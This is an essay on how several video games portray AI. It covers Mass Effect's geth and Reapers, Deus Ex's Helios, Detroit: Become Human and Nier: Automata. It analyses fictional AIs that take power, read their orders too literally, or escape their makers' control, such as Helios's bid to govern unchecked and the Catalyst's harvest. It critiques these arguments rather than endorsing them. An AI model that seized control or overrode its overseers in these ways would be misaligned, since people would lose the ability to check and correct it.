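| Settled a quarrel between Tali and Legion without losing either's loyalty | *Mass Effect 2* | 1 |
| Completed the mission to find the quarian admiral Koris | *Mass Effect 3* | 1 |
| Saved Koris during it | *Mass Effect 3* | 1 |

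There are seven points in all, so a player who rewrote the heretics can still make peace but needs every other point. The game never shows the total. The system is fairly persuasive as procedural rhetoric, because no speech can end the war unless both sides already have reasons to trust the speaker. One item is awkward, because Shepard helps bring about peace with the geth by concealing that a quarian admiral experimented on them. The concealment preserves Tali's standing among her people, who wouldn't listen to her without it.

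Legion dies even if peace holds, because it has to break itself up to spread the code. Before doing so, it says "I" for the first time. Afterwards the geth help build quarian settlements. Some also run inside quarians' protective suits, where they imitate mild infections to train immune systems weakened by centuries on sterile ships.

### What players chose

According to figures BioWare published in 2021 for *Legendary Edition*, its remaster of the trilogy, 80 per cent of players made peace on Rannoch, 11 per cent sided with the geth and 9 per cent with the quarians (AIPT, 2021). Kotaku reported the company's 2013 figures for people who had finished the original game, of whom 37 per cent had sided with the geth and 27 per cent with the quarians. If everyone else made peace, they made up 36 per cent.

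The rise in peaceful outcomes over eight years probably came from differences in players' saved games and knowledge of the story, rather than a change in their attitudes. Many people who bought the original third game had no saved file from the second, so they couldn't make peace even if they wanted to. The remaster includes all three games, and many of its buyers already knew the story. TheGamer also suspects that people looked up the right answers online, which would help explain why so many of the 2021 results are lopsided.

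The choices of players who did not make peace may be better evidence of sympathy, since they had to let one side die. Of these players, 58 per cent chose the geth in 2013 and 55 per cent in 2021, although most had once spent a whole game shooting at them. Some players will have been thinking about Tali, or about which fleet would be more use against the Reapers, so the figures don't cleanly measure support for machine rights.

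### The case for the harvest

The Reapers are enormous living ships, each made from the remains of a people they have harvested. The one on Rannoch tells Shepard as it dies that the Reapers stand for order and organic life for chaos. The full explanation comes in the last scene from the Catalyst, the AI that directs them, which appears as a child. Its argument runs roughly like this:

1. Organic peoples who advance far enough build intelligent machines.
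2. The machines eventually rebel against their makers.
3. Left alone, they would in the end destroy all organic life, including species too young to have built anything.
4. Harvesting a people and storing it in a Reaper preserves it.
5. The Reapers should therefore harvest every advanced people about once in 50,000 years, and leave the younger ones to develop.

*Leviathan*, an expansion BioWare released in August 2012, explains where the Catalyst came from. The Leviathans were a sea-dwelling species that ruled others by controlling their minds. Their subjects kept building machines that killed their makers, which deprived the Leviathans of tribute. The Leviathans therefore built an intelligence and ordered it to preserve life. It decided that the Leviathans were part of the problem and turned them into the first Reaper. One of the few survivors tells Shepard that there was no mistake, since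 the intelligence still serves its purpose.

This is outer misalignment on a galactic scale, and it resembles *Soma*'s WAU, which also had orders to keep people alive. The Catalyst is itself an example of the problem it describes, a machine that turned on its makers, although it was trying to carry out their order.

### Do the machines always rebel?

The claim that advanced peoples build thinking machines holds up well in the games, where people pursue AI research even though most of the galaxy has outlawed it. The claim about rebellion also has more support than the Reapers' critics tend to admit. Javik, a survivor of the previous cycle who joins the crew in another expansion, remembers that his people also fought a war with machines.

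The geth fought the quarians only after the quarians tried to kill them, so "rebel" overstates what they did. The scholar Kelly Aliano has discussed the geth in terms of a possible "robot revolution", but they never set out to overthrow anyone. Their later attacks on organic peoples are even weaker evidence that machines rebel against their makers. A Reaper recruited the heretic geth, and other Reapers took control of the geth at Rannoch, so the Reapers helped cause the wars they cite as proof.

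EDI, the AI aboard Shepard's ship, the *Normandy*, is a more direct counterexample. Cerberus, a human-supremacist group, built her partly from Reaper technology and fitted her with restraints. During an attack in *Mass Effect 2*, the pilot, Joker, has to remove them so that she can save the ship. She stays with the crew and keeps making jokes, whereas removing the AI's restraints in *System Shock* leads to a massacre.

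In the third game, EDI acquires a robot body, asks Shepard how people decide what matters, and rewrites her own self-preservation code so that she would risk destruction for Joker. This fits Bostrom's theory, because a machine that values survival only as a means to other goals could have good reason to die for a person it cares about.

EDI, the friendliest machine in the trilogy, began by killing people. In the first game, Shepard can fight a military training program on the Moon that has turned on the soldiers around it. EDI later reveals that this program was an early version of her and says it woke up confused and under attack. She became safe to live with only because someone rebuilt her and others later treated her well.

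### A billion years of risk

The Reapers have much less evidence that machines would destroy all organic life. The geth didn't even wipe out the quarians. The Leviathans' subjects died, but plenty of life remained for the intelligence to protect. Since then, the Reapers have ended every cycle before anyone could find out what the machines would have done.

The Catalyst's best reply is that a short peace proves very little. The ceasefire on Rannoch is only weeks old when Shepard hears the argument, and even a few decades would be a short time for an AI that may have been at work for a billion years. The geth left the quarians alone for three centuries, which is 0.6 per cent of one cycle.

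A small risk also adds up over time. Suppose the chance that machines wipe out all organic life is one in a thousand per century. Life would have about a 61 per cent chance of surviving 50,000 years, about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving a million, and practically no chance of surviving a billion. Peace on Rannoch shows that machines and their makers can coexist, but the Catalyst's prediction would still come true if machines wiped out organic life even once.

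That calculation assumes the risk never falls. If it halved every thousand years, as peoples and machines got used to living together, the chance of life surviving for ever would be about 98 per cent. So the argument depends on whether people can learn to make machines safer, and Rannoch is at least some evidence that they can. The harvest prevents anyone from finding out, because it kills everybody who has learned anything and leaves the next peoples to repeat the same mistakes.

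Even if the risk is as high as the Catalyst thinks, the harvest doesn't follow. The Reapers can defeat every civilisation in the galaxy at once, so they could presumably wait for a murderous machine army to appear and destroy that instead.

The claim that harvesting preserves people is the easiest to reject. The Reapers reduce their victims to raw material, and whatever survives inside a Reaper fights to do the same to others. On Rannoch, Shepard can tell the dying Reaper that the people used to make it have been avenged, which makes sense only if those people are dead.

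### The endings and the protest

*Mass Effect 3* originally offered up to three endings. Destroy kills the Reapers along with every other AI, including EDI and the geth. Control kills Shepard, whose mind then directs the Reapers. Synthesis merges organic and machine life. For players who had made peace between the geth and the quarians on Rannoch, the most obvious way to stop the Reapers also killed the geth.

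Mass Effect 3 came out on 6 March 2012, and within days players were angry about its endings. They organised a campaign that raised more than $80,000 for charity, and sent BioWare 400 cupcakes that had red, green or blue icing but tasted the same. The colours matched the three endings, which used mostly the same footage in different tints. Casey Hudson, the director, had said before release that players wouldn't be able to sort the endings into A, B and C.

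Much of the protest was about how five years of decisions went into one military score, and most of them made little difference to what players saw at the end. For example, the choice about the heretics moves points from one fleet to another, but the total is the same either way for players who make peace. A fan's guide, *List of war assets in ME3 and how to get them*, calculates that a player who avoided the multiplayer mode could reach about 3,715 points. Players needed at least 4,000 to see a brief shot suggesting that Shepard survives the Destroy ending.

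Other players objected to the Catalyst's argument. They had just watched the geth and quarians stop fighting, with EDI standing on the bridge, and Shepard couldn't mention this to the Catalyst. This objection is separate from the complaint about recycled footage. More varied endings would not have improved the Catalyst's logic, and a player who found the logic sound could still resent the footage.

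BioWare released a free *Extended Cut* on 26 June. It added scenes about the fate of the crew and the galaxy, and according to the same guide it lowered the score needed for Shepard to survive to 3,100. These changes addressed much of the complaint about choice. For players who rejected the argument, it let Shepard question the Catalyst at greater length and added a fourth ending, Refuse, in which Shepard turns down every offer. The Reapers then complete the harvest, and only a later civilisation, warned by records a crew member left behind, escapes the cycle.

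Many players took the Refuse ending as a punishment for complaining. The ending is defensible, since the Reapers are just as strong even if the Catalyst's argument is bad, and Shepard has no way to beat them without the Crucible. But the new scenes still don't let Shepard bring up Rannoch, so the Catalyst never has to answer the best evidence against its argument.

### What is left of the series in 2026

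BioWare (2026) announced on 21 October that it was closing and that early development of the next *Mass Effect* was ending. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Video game developer BioWare shuts down, next 'Mass Effect' canceled* that the decision came from BioWare's owner, Electronic Arts, which was laying off about 400 people. A trailer that seems to come from the cancelled game leaked the next day. Harte (2026) gives the title as *Mass Effect Universe* in *A Mass Effect 5 Trailer Featuring Liara Appears To Have Leaked*. Leaked plot details, also unconfirmed, made the geth one of three superpowers in a galactic cold war.

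Amazon's television series is apparently still going ahead. *Mass Effect TV series reportedly still in the works despite BioWare shutdown* (Law, 2026) names Doug Jung as showrunner and Daniel Casey as main writer, but gives no release date. The series is set after the trilogy and tells a new story. In *N7 DAY 2025*, executive producer Gamble (2025) told fans that it wouldn't retell Shepard's story, because "that's YOUR story, isn't it?"

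PC Gamer points out that a Mass Effect series set after the trilogy will need to treat one of the endings as canon. If a geth appears in it, either Shepard didn't choose the Destroy ending, which wipes out the geth, or someone has rebuilt them.

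## Deus Ex and endings in which humans merge with AI

The Synthesis ending of *Mass Effect 3* merges all organic and machine life. *Deus Ex* (Ion Storm, 2000) has a smaller version of this idea, in which one man can merge with one AI and rule the world. The game takes place in the 2050s, during a plague called the Gray Death. The player character, JC Denton, has microscopic machines in his body that give him unusual abilities, and works for UNATCO, a United Nations anti-terrorist force. He learns that UNATCO is controlled by Majestic 12, a secret group led by the billionaire Bob Page that is spreading the plague. Page is a former member of the Illuminati, an older conspiracy that wants its power back.

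### An AI that classes its makers as terrorists

Morgan Everett, who leads the Illuminati, designed a surveillance AI called Daedalus to pick out subversive messages from the terabytes that governments could intercept but couldn't sort. A little of its code ran on every communication device on the planet. Majestic 12 used Daedalus to find terrorists until it began treating Majestic 12 as terrorists too. It cut off UNATCO's surveillance and helped JC escape from a cell. JC assumes that Daedalus rebelled, but Everett calls its behavior "more of a pattern-matching error" in dialogue transcribed on Deus Ex Wiki.

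It's hard to see what the error was. Page lets the plague spread so that frightened politicians will obey him in return for a vaccine, which is terrorism by most definitions. Daedalus is misaligned because Majestic 12 wanted it to go after only the group's enemies, but nobody built in an exception for the group itself. Like the WAU in *Soma*, Daedalus follows its order too literally, but it does good where the WAU does harm, because its order was better than what Majestic 12 intended.

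The same kind of classification can also kill innocent people. The fan page *Deus Ex* reproduces a news story from the game in which a patrol robot in Paris mistakes three people on their way home from a café for terrorists and shoots them. It keeps trying to fire after it runs out of bullets, and a soldier can't shut it down.

Ion Storm originally planned a kinder Daedalus. According to Deus Ex Wiki, in an early design document Daedalus notices how ruthless the world's leaders are, discovers that people made the plague, and turns against Majestic 12 while looking for a cure. The studio cut almost all of this, so in the finished game Daedalus changes sides without needing to sympathise with anyone.

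Page replaces Daedalus with Icarus, a modified copy that is supposed to be easier to control. Icarus hunts both Daedalus and JC, and a terminal in Paris displays "ICARUS FOUND YOU!!!" Everett gives Daedalus new abilities, such as wiping a rival's memory, and has JC connect it to the US military networks so that it can attack. Page has been listening and is prepared. Daedalus and Icarus fuse into a new AI, Helios, and Page believes he has won. He plans to link himself to Helios, but it prefers JC.

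### Morpheus and the wish to be watched

Players who explore Everett's house in Paris can find Morpheus, the prototype for Daedalus, in a locked room. Everett used it to entertain party guests, who could ask it about themselves. Morpheus tells JC that people have always wanted someone to observe and judge them, and that groups would fall apart without this desire. It says that God once met this need, then fame did, and surveillance systems will be next. The Deus Ex Wiki's list of its lines includes "God was a dream of good government" and a prediction that people will soon make a God with their own hands.

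Morpheus has a biased sample. The people it has met are mostly guests who asked a machine to talk about them, so it has learned little about people who would rather be left alone. People can also want attention without wanting to be judged by someone who controls the police. A person who posts holiday photographs hopes that friends will look at them, but may still object if the tax office does.

Sheldon Pacotti, who wrote dialogue for all the game's AIs, later found that part of the prediction had come true faster than he expected. He told Vice that the eagerness of governments, companies and social media users to collect personal data had taken him "completely by surprise".

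Everett isn't sure how to treat Morpheus. He writes in his notebook that it has been moody and that he could run a full set of tests to find out why. He is reluctant because Morpheus might find the tests unpleasant, then worries that he is thinking of it too much like a person.

### Three plans for the world

In the last mission, JC enters Area 51, where the world's communications meet, to stop Page. Everett, Helios and Tracer Tong, a scientist from Hong Kong, each ask him to do something different there. Deus Ex Wiki lists the tasks and the quotation that closes each ending:

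| Whose plan | Who would rule | What the player has to do | Closing quotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everett's | The Illuminati, in secret, with JC among them | Shut down four reactors and throw a switch to kill Page | "Better to reign in hell, than serve in heaven" (Milton) |
| Tong's | Small local governments | Cut the coolant, disable the failsafes and blow up the base | "But today we kneel only to truth" (Kahlil Gibran) |
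| Helios's | JC and Helios as one being | Unlock the uplink, start the main router and go to Helios | "If there were no god, it would be necessary to invent him" (Voltaire) |

Everett thinks the system works but the wrong man is running it. In dialogue quoted in PC Gamer's *The Deus Ex decision*, he promises JC "a compassionate conspiracy". But Page was Everett's own protégé, so the Illuminati have already shown that they can't keep such people out. Everett is not very compassionate either. He keeps his old mentor frozen in his house and makes him false promises.

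Tong blames the global communications network. As long as technology reaches everywhere, he argues, "someone will have the world in the palm of his hand", whether that is Page or Everett. He wants to go back to city-states small enough for their citizens to understand. His is the only plan that removes the means of ruling the world, but people also use the network to trade and to treat the sick. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Is Deus Ex Still The Best Game Ever?* says the plan would condemn billions to misery and death. Its writer had chosen Tong's plan fifteen years earlier, aged 22, but merged with Helios the second time.

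### Helios makes its case

According to nulltheorem, in *The Same Wound, Two Outcomes*, Helios argues that people invented democratic institutions because they knew how unfit they were to govern themselves. Helios calls itself a more advanced solution to the same problem. But checks and balances exist mainly because nobody, however able, can be trusted with unchecked power. The same reasoning supports limits on Helios, which is asking for unchecked power.

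Helios also says it should govern because it has no ambition. A lack of ambition would set it apart from SHODAN, who wants worship, but wouldn't make it safe. By Bostrom's argument, even a machine whose only goal is an orderly world has good reason to take control and keep it. Helios starts taking control before it merges with JC. PC Gamer notes that it outlaws the triads and orders the police in Hong Kong to clear the roadblocks.

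Helios wants "human understanding" from JC. It presumably has plenty of facts about people already, since it can read their messages and has files going back almost a hundred years. Tom Francis, who argued for the merger in PC Gamer, thought Helios needed a moral compass, because it is "sentient enough to want something, but he doesn't know what". That is a more plausible reason to merge, but it makes the choice of human extremely important.

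JC is an odd choice for the merger. Page had him raised at a Majestic 12 school so the group could supervise his development. Players also decide how violent he is, and early on his brother Paul praises or scolds him accordingly. Yet the ending depends only on what JC does in the final mission, so he becomes the same ruler whether he has killed everyone he could or spared them.

Francis was confident anyway, reasoning that a dictator can go wrong only through stupidity or evil, that Helios wasn't stupid and that he wasn't evil. But a clever and decent ruler can still misjudge what other people want, and may not find out if they have no way to remove him. The merged ruler would also control the network that any opposition would need to organise. Ion Storm seems to have known how this looked. According to GameBanshee's *Merge with Helios AI Ending*, one of the passwords on the way to the merger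 is "panopticon", the name of a prison designed to let one guard watch every inmate.

It is also unclear whose goals would survive. When they merge, Helios tells JC, "You will be who you will be. We are our choices." This doesn't answer the question. If Helios already has a firm goal, Bostrom would expect it to merge only if it thought the result would serve that goal, so JC would have to change. If it has no firm goal, JC might supply one, but then he had little reason to rely on its earlier promises about good government. Either way, JC can't check before merging, and afterwards he would no longer be quite the same person.

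The essayist nulltheorem, who is more hopeful, compares Helios with AM, the computer that tortures the last humans in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*, and argues that AM might have turned out differently if a human had been there to argue with it. JC does argue with Helios, defending democratic struggle for its own sake, and Helios waits for him to decide. On this reading, his resistance shows that he has what Helios lacks. But the merger would give Helios JC's values while removing him as an independent critic.

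The rest of the game makes merging feel natural. Players spend many hours installing machines in JC's body, and nearly every one makes him more capable, so merging with Helios looks like the final upgrade. This fits the argument in Geraci's *Video Games and the Transhuman Inclination* that games can promote transhumanist thinking among people who don't belong to transhumanist groups. But in *Choice*, a 2008 discussion on MobyGames, one player rejected the merger because computers "can't be trusted", giving SHODAN as an example. The player enjoyed using Tong's plan to silence the people who had been talking in JC's head all game.

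### Linking every mind

*Deus Ex: Invisible War* (2003) takes place about twenty years after the first game, with a new player character, Alex D. According to Deus Ex Wiki, all three endings of the first game are partly true. JC destroyed the network, which caused a worldwide collapse, and merged with Helios. The Illuminati survived and now secretly run two organisations that pretend to be rivals.

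According to Deus Ex Wiki, the merger went badly because defects in the tiny machines in JC's body caused turmoil between his mind and Helios. His allies hid him in Antarctica until they could improve the machines. Blaming the machines is convenient because it treats a conflict between two minds as a hardware fault. If JC and Helios disagreed about how to govern, better machines might help them communicate but wouldn't settle who was right.

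JC and Helios now want to put such machines into everyone so that Helios can read all human thought and govern accordingly. The plan addresses one objection to the first merger, that a single man is too small a sample of humanity. But unlike Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition, it would start from what people think now, including their prejudices and passing moods. Helios would have to decide which thoughts to act on.

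The second plan would also make Helios much harder to oppose, because it would know about a plot as soon as anyone thought of it, while under the first people could still plot in private. Alex makes this decision for the whole world, too. PC Gamer thought the writers liked this ending best, since it seems to lead to a perfect society. But if Helios can read every mind and shape what people do, a lack of complaints afterwards wouldn't show that people were right to trust it.

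### Synthesis and consent

In *Mass Effect 3*, Shepard can die to release energy that changes every living thing and machine in the galaxy. The Catalyst, the AI that directs the Reapers, says that organic beings will gain built-in technology and machines will finally understand organic life. It believes this will end the cycle of war because the two sides will no longer be different kinds of being. Like Helios, it treats human understanding as what machines lack.

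The main argument for Synthesis is that it stops the harvest and spares the geth and EDI, who die in the Destroy ending. Unlike Control, it also doesn't leave the Reapers under the command of one mind. A player who has just made peace between the geth and the quarians may reasonably see it as the only ending that doesn't betray either of them.

Its reasoning is weak, however. The heretic geth were the same kind of machine as the other geth, yet they planned to rewrite the others' minds. Humans have also fought one another for thousands of years, though they are all one species. The war between the quarians and the geth began out of fear, and two peoples could still fear each other even if both had the same glowing circuits under their skin.

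The objection about consent is stronger. Shepard permanently alters the body of every creature in the galaxy, and almost none of them know that anyone is making the decision. In the *Extended Cut*, the Catalyst says that earlier attempts failed because organic life wasn't ready and that such a change can't be forced, yet it seems to count Shepard's agreement as everyone's.

Defenders of Synthesis can reply that there is no time to ask, and that nobody asked the geth whether they would accept Destroy either. This reply is fair for the geth, who would otherwise die, but less convincing for a farmer on a distant planet who would have survived Destroy unchanged. The farmer may be happy after Synthesis, but if it also changed what the farmer wants, that happiness can't substitute for permission. JC's first merger is less troubling in this respect because it alters only the mind of someone who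 agreed.

### Leaving the choice to the end

A Rock Paper Shotgun writer rejected the common complaint that *Deus Ex* springs three endings on the player at the last minute. He had come to believe it himself, but when he replayed the game he decided it was "complete nonsense". Characters argue about government from the start, and the player has to carry out the chosen plan through a series of tasks in a huge level, and can still change their mind along the way. Some critics of games like this go further than the original complaint and say that such a last-minute choice lets the writers raise a political question without answering it.

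The reply is convincing about the lack of warning, but less convincing about the lack of an answer. Each ending stops after a short scene and a quotation, before anyone has to live under the new government. This seems to have been intentional. A guide for the game's testers said that the player could set the world right, and that "All you have to do is figure out what 'right' means".

Developers have a practical reason to put the largest choice last. *Shoot, Strafe, Soliloquy*, an essay on the University of Warwick's website, points out that they have to make content in advance for every outcome. If ten choices each split the story in two, the studio needs 1,024 versions of it. A choice at the end needs only a few short films. Warren Spector, who directed *Deus Ex*, wrote in a review of its development that even the different routes through ordinary missions had to be planned by hand, because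 the simulation was too shallow to produce enough of them.

The developers' other comments also suggest that the endings came from a mixture of old ideas and limited time. According to Deus Ex Wiki, an early concept for the game already let JC merge with an AI, called Adam, on a space station named Helios. Spector also wanted a fourth ending in which JC joins Page, but the team ran out of time. Page still offers JC control of Europe in the finished game. Harvey Smith, the lead designer, directed the sequel and combined all three endings because he found that more interesting than any one of them. As a result, the sequel didn't discard any player's choice, but none of the choices had worked as planned.

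The complaint fits *Deus Ex: Human Revolution* (2011) better. In this prequel by Eidos Montréal, Adam Jensen, a security chief with artificial limbs, reaches the control room of an Arctic base after a signal has driven people with such implants mad. Eliza, an AI newsreader, offers him four options. He can broadcast the truth and turn people against implants, blame a group that opposes implants, release a story that helps the Illuminati, or destroy the base so that nobody there can tell the story. The player chooses by pressing a button, then hears a speech by Jensen that varies with the choice and with how much he has killed.

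The choice is still interesting because it gives the player the power over public belief that Page has in the first game. Three of the options determine which story people hear, and even the truthful one steers them towards a policy. Discover's *The Human Future Remains Unchosen* argues that failing to choose is a choice with consequences. This applies to destroying the base, and arguably to a studio that leaves the question open. But a prequel has little room to show those consequences, since every option has to lead to the world of the first game.

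A remaster of *Deus Ex* was due in February 2026 and would have introduced Helios to new players. Aspyr announced it in autumn 2025, and Petryszyn (2026), in *Co dalej z Deus Ex Remastered?*, recalls that players and one of the original art directors, Jerry O'Flaherty, attacked how it looked. Aspyr then withdrew the release date and refunded advance orders. GenerationAmiga's *Deus Ex Remastered is still in the works after its indefinite delay* (2026) reported in September that work was continuing, with no new date. The argument about the remaster has so far been about its graphics, and reviewers can't yet judge how Helios's offer sounds to new players.

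## Playing as the android in Detroit and Nier: Automata

In *Detroit: Become Human*, which the French studio Quantic Dream released in 2018, the player controls an android from the opening scenes. The story takes place in 2038, when a company called CyberLife sells androids that look just like people, apart from a light on the temple and the badges they have to wear. The androids clean houses, mend roads and look after children, and many humans have lost their jobs to them.

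Players switch between three androids. Kara keeps house for Todd, an unemployed drug addict who is violent towards her and his young daughter, Alice. Markus looks after Carl, a rich old painter who treats him like a human being, and later leads an uprising. Connor is a prototype detective whom CyberLife sends to help the Detroit police hunt "deviants", androids that no longer follow their programming.

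### The red wall

The player first sees Kara's world through her eyes, in a shop where an employee is returning her to Todd after a repair that wiped her memory. Craig (2021) notes in *Robots, AI, Automation, and Those Who Define Them* that the employee tells her to register her name as if he were talking to a smart speaker. The next chapters are mostly errands and housework. If Markus walks the wrong way while fetching paint for Carl, the game displays a message in red letters that the paint shop is not in that direction.

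One night Todd orders Kara to stay where she is and goes after Alice. The player can see what is about to happen, but Kara won't walk. Todd's order appears in front of her as a red wall, and the player has to press a series of buttons to make her break through it. She then becomes a deviant and can go upstairs. If the player leaves her standing there, Alice dies.

The wall works well because players have also been obeying orders and have already bumped into the red letters. But players have less freedom than the wall suggests. Markus breaks his wall whatever the player wants, and Kara must break hers for her story to continue. Only Connor can stay obedient to the end. Bubnowska (2025) argues in *How decisive are you while playing a video game?* that the game's choices are partly an illusion because the story steers players towards set outcomes, which seems right for Kara and Markus.

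Gizmodo's *The Casual Inhumanity of How Detroit* complains that the androids' sentience "gets treated like a light switch". The androids call themselves people, but players don't learn why they think so. Breaking through the wall also combines disobeying and feeling into a single event, although either can happen without the other. Bostrom's paperclip maximizer would defy its makers without feeling anything, and an android could presumably be miserable for years while doing everything Todd told it to.

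### Felt from the inside

Craig describes two views of deviants among people in the story. CyberLife says that deviancy is a software error and that androids only seem to have emotions. Others believe that deviants are self-aware and deserve rights. Someone watching Kara from across the room would find it hard to tell which view is true.

Players of *Detroit* hardly have to ask whether Kara is conscious, because they have seen events from her perspective and wanted her to move. This is the game's main argument that androids are conscious, but it is weak because the fear was the player's. Players also do the thinking for the AI in *Universal Paperclips*, and few conclude that it is frightened. Kara has an actress's face and voice, which makes it much easier to believe that the player's feelings are hers.

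Detroit is better at showing what would follow if androids were conscious. Todd says at the shop that a car hit Kara. Once players see his temper, they will probably guess that he broke her himself, and that wiping her memory removed the only witness.

Some players don't accept the androids as people. *But They're My Avatar* (2020), an interview study of players, found that the androids' emotions, or lack of them, were a main theme in how players explained their decisions. One player who had killed another android for its parts said, "I needed them and they weren't using them," and also said that the android was a machine and couldn't feel pain.

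Late in Detroit, Kara learns that Alice is an android too, a replacement for the daughter whom Todd's wife took away. Players have spent hours protecting Alice without being able to tell her from a human girl, and they now have to decide whether this changes anything. If they still care about her, they have accepted that what she is made of doesn't matter.

### A fish and a revolution

Connor's first case is a deviant who is holding a girl hostage on a roof. On the way there, he can find a tropical fish flapping beside a broken tank. Putting it back doesn't help the hostage, but "Software Instability" appears on the screen with an upward arrow, because CyberLife regards unnecessary kindness as a fault. The message resembles the value drift warning in *Universal Paperclips*, but many players of *Detroit* want the drift.

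After each chapter, a flowchart shows the path the player took and the paths they missed. It can also show what share of players worldwide made each choice. *Rise of the machines* (Holl, 2019) reports that, as of August 2018, 64 per cent of players had saved the fish, 6 per cent had left it on the floor and 30 per cent had never examined it. About nine in ten of those who examined the fish therefore saved it.

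The sample is probably very large, since 1.5 million people had played within ten weeks, but Holl didn't know how many of them the percentages covered or how people who played a chapter twice were counted. Someone who saved the fish the first time might well leave it the second time to see what happened.

Holl and Melzer (2022), in *Moral Minds in Gaming*, used these statistics to study the whole game. They classed 73 per cent of its decisions as morally relevant, and found that players tended to behave well, more so under time pressure and when nonhuman characters were involved. *Kill or Spare* reports a laboratory experiment in which 101 people played four chapters after hearing that their character was either moral or immoral. Most players in both groups chose the decent option.

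A deviant's conduct in Detroit depends heavily on the player, and most players are nice. As a result, they get little sense of what it would be like to release a machine whose values nobody had checked.

Connor makes his largest choice aboard Jericho, a derelict ship where the deviants hide, while pointing a gun at Markus. If the player breaks Connor's wall, he changes sides and goes to CyberLife's tower to wake the androids stored there. Another Connor, still loyal to the company, tries to stop him and may be holding his human partner, Hank, hostage. If Connor got on badly with Hank earlier, Hank may already have killed himself.

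If the player doesn't break the wall, Connor keeps hunting deviants. During the final protest he takes a sniper rifle onto a roof to kill Markus, and either Hank or a police team comes to stop him. Saving the fish is a small early step towards breaking the wall, but a player who saved it can still reach the roof scene.

### The public's opinion

The game tracks public opinion as Markus's followers break into shops, march and appear on television. Killing people generally lowers it, and restraint raises it. If Markus chooses a peaceful last stand, soldiers surround him and a few survivors. A song or a kiss can then persuade the president to call off the attack, but only if enough of the public already sympathises.

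The same measure can affect Kara, who may be trying to cross into Canada with Alice. A border guard can tell that they are androids, and he lets them through if the public has come to support the uprising. Although Kara never asked for a revolution, her family's survival can depend on what Markus did on television.

This is a good way to connect two stories, but it makes the androids' rights depend on how much people like them. If Alice is a person, public opinion doesn't change that. Kotaku had a similar worry about a scene in which Markus's followers damage a city square while a meter rates their actions on a scale from violent to passive. David Cage, who wrote and directed the game, replied that the meter appeared only in that scene and that the full story was "not binary".

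### Was the revolt CyberLife's plan?

If Connor joins the uprising and it succeeds, he stands behind Markus during the victory speech. Amanda, the program through which CyberLife gives him instructions, pulls his mind into a snowstorm. She tells him that the company had planned for him to become a deviant and had been waiting for the right moment to take back control. Meanwhile, his real hand is reaching for a gun. The player has to find an emergency exit that the androids' inventor, Elijah Kamski, hinted at earlier, and Markus may die if the player fails.

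It isn't clear how much CyberLife planned. The company may only have let its detective, Connor, change sides so that he would get close to the deviants' leader. There is less reason to think it arranged the whole revolt, since the revolt threatens its business and Kara and Markus broke their orders without Connor's help.

Even the smaller plan is uncomfortable for players who remember sparing Markus as their own decision. But the choice was still Connor's even though CyberLife predicted it, just as a child still chooses a cake when the parents know which one it will be. When CyberLife moves Connor's hand, he isn't choosing. Breaking the wall freed him from his instructions, but CyberLife could still control him another way.

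In *Horizon Zero Dawn*, Ted Faro dooms the world by selling robots with no back door. In *Detroit*, CyberLife keeps a back door into Connor, and most players will badly want it to fail. Someone who knew Connor only as an armed police robot that had stopped taking orders might be glad the company could still take control of him.

### "My story's about androids"

In Detroit, androids ride in a separate compartment on the bus. A woman named Rose smuggles them to Canada, as the Underground Railroad did for people escaping slavery, and tells Kara that androids are suffering what Black people suffered. Markus can say in a speech, "I can't breathe, but I'm alive". The Daily Dot connects this line with the last words of Eric Garner, a Black man who died in 2014 after a New York police officer put him in a chokehold. Kotaku compares the androids' triangles and armbands to the badges that the Nazis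 forced on Jews and other prisoners, and notes that the androids can sing a song that came from American slaves.

Cage told Kotaku before release that people could see parallels if they wished, "but my story's about androids who want to be free". He named Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* as his main influence. In Vice's *David Cage Wants to Know What You'd Do to Fight*, he said he had no message and wanted to ask players what they would do for their rights.

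The reply doesn't fit the game very well, because the game's makers chose that song, even if they left players to decide what the story means. Gizmodo mainly criticizes the game for using Black characters as symbols and oversimplifying the history it borrows. Luther, a large Black android, is frightening at first and becomes gentle only after he sees how Kara cares for Alice.

Rose's comparison is also a poor argument about machines because it assumes that a household robot is a person. Slaves were always people, and the laws that denied it were wrong, but whether a robot is a person is an open question. Players who doubt that androids can feel may seem to be siding with slave owners, when they might only want better evidence.

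### Fighting for people who are gone

Slant Magazine's harsh review of *Detroit* lists *Nier: Automata* among the smarter stories about self-aware androids. PlatinumGames released *Nier: Automata* in 2017, with Yoko Taro as director. In the distant future, aliens have invaded Earth with an army of machines, and the last humans are said to have fled to the Moon. An android force called YoRHa fights to win the planet back for them. The player controls 2B, a soldier, then her partner 9S, a scout who hacks machines, and later A2, a deserter.

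Nearly everything YoRHa's soldiers believe about the war is false. Humanity died out long ago, and other androids invented the council on the Moon so that their side would have something to fight for. The enemy machines have already killed the aliens who built them.

The machines in Nier: Automata were ordered to defeat the enemy. Their network worked out that winning would leave them with nothing to do, so they let the war go on. Their wish to keep having a purpose is much more human than a wish only for victory, which would have led them to win and stop.

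Many machines in *Nier: Automata* have left their network and copy human customs to find a purpose. Some rock an empty cradle. A group in a forest serves a baby king who will never grow up, because machines don't. Others start a religion and begin killing for it. A gentle machine called Pascal runs a peaceful village and teaches its children about fear to keep them safe. When enemies attack, the children are so frightened that they kill themselves. Pascal has to decide what to teach, much as a parent does, whereas the geth in *Mass Effect* asked whether they had souls.

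9S eventually learns that YoRHa's creators planned to discard its soldiers. Once the soldiers had made the story about the Moon believable, a back door would let the machines destroy them, so that nobody could reveal the truth. The creators thought it would be cruel to do this to soldiers with ordinary android minds, so they built them around cores taken from machines and decided that these soldiers didn't count. 2B has known part of this for some time. Her real job is to kill 9S whenever he gets too close to the secret.

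### Chips and second tellings

Yeung (2020), a thesis on Nier: Automata and the ethics of AI, treats the game's menus as part of the story. 2B's abilities are chips that take up limited space in her body. The health bar and the map are chips too, so a player can remove them to make room for something that makes her stronger. If the player removes the chip that holds her operating system, she dies at once and the credits roll. This is one of the game's 26 endings.

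It's partly a joke, but the same point would be hard to make in dialogue. Players usually think of a menu as theirs and the body on the screen as the character's. Here the menu is inside 2B, and tidying it carelessly kills her. If she dies in battle, by contrast, the player continues in a new body with a copy of her memories, which raises the problem of copied minds that *Soma* explores.

After the first set of credits, the player replays much of the story as 9S. This time it opens with the player controlling a small machine that is carrying a bucket of oil to its broken brother. The machine walks slowly and can trip and spill the oil. The game also gives histories to many of the machines that the player cut down as 2B. A huge, shrieking opera singer, for example, had been trying to make herself beautiful for a machine that ignored her.

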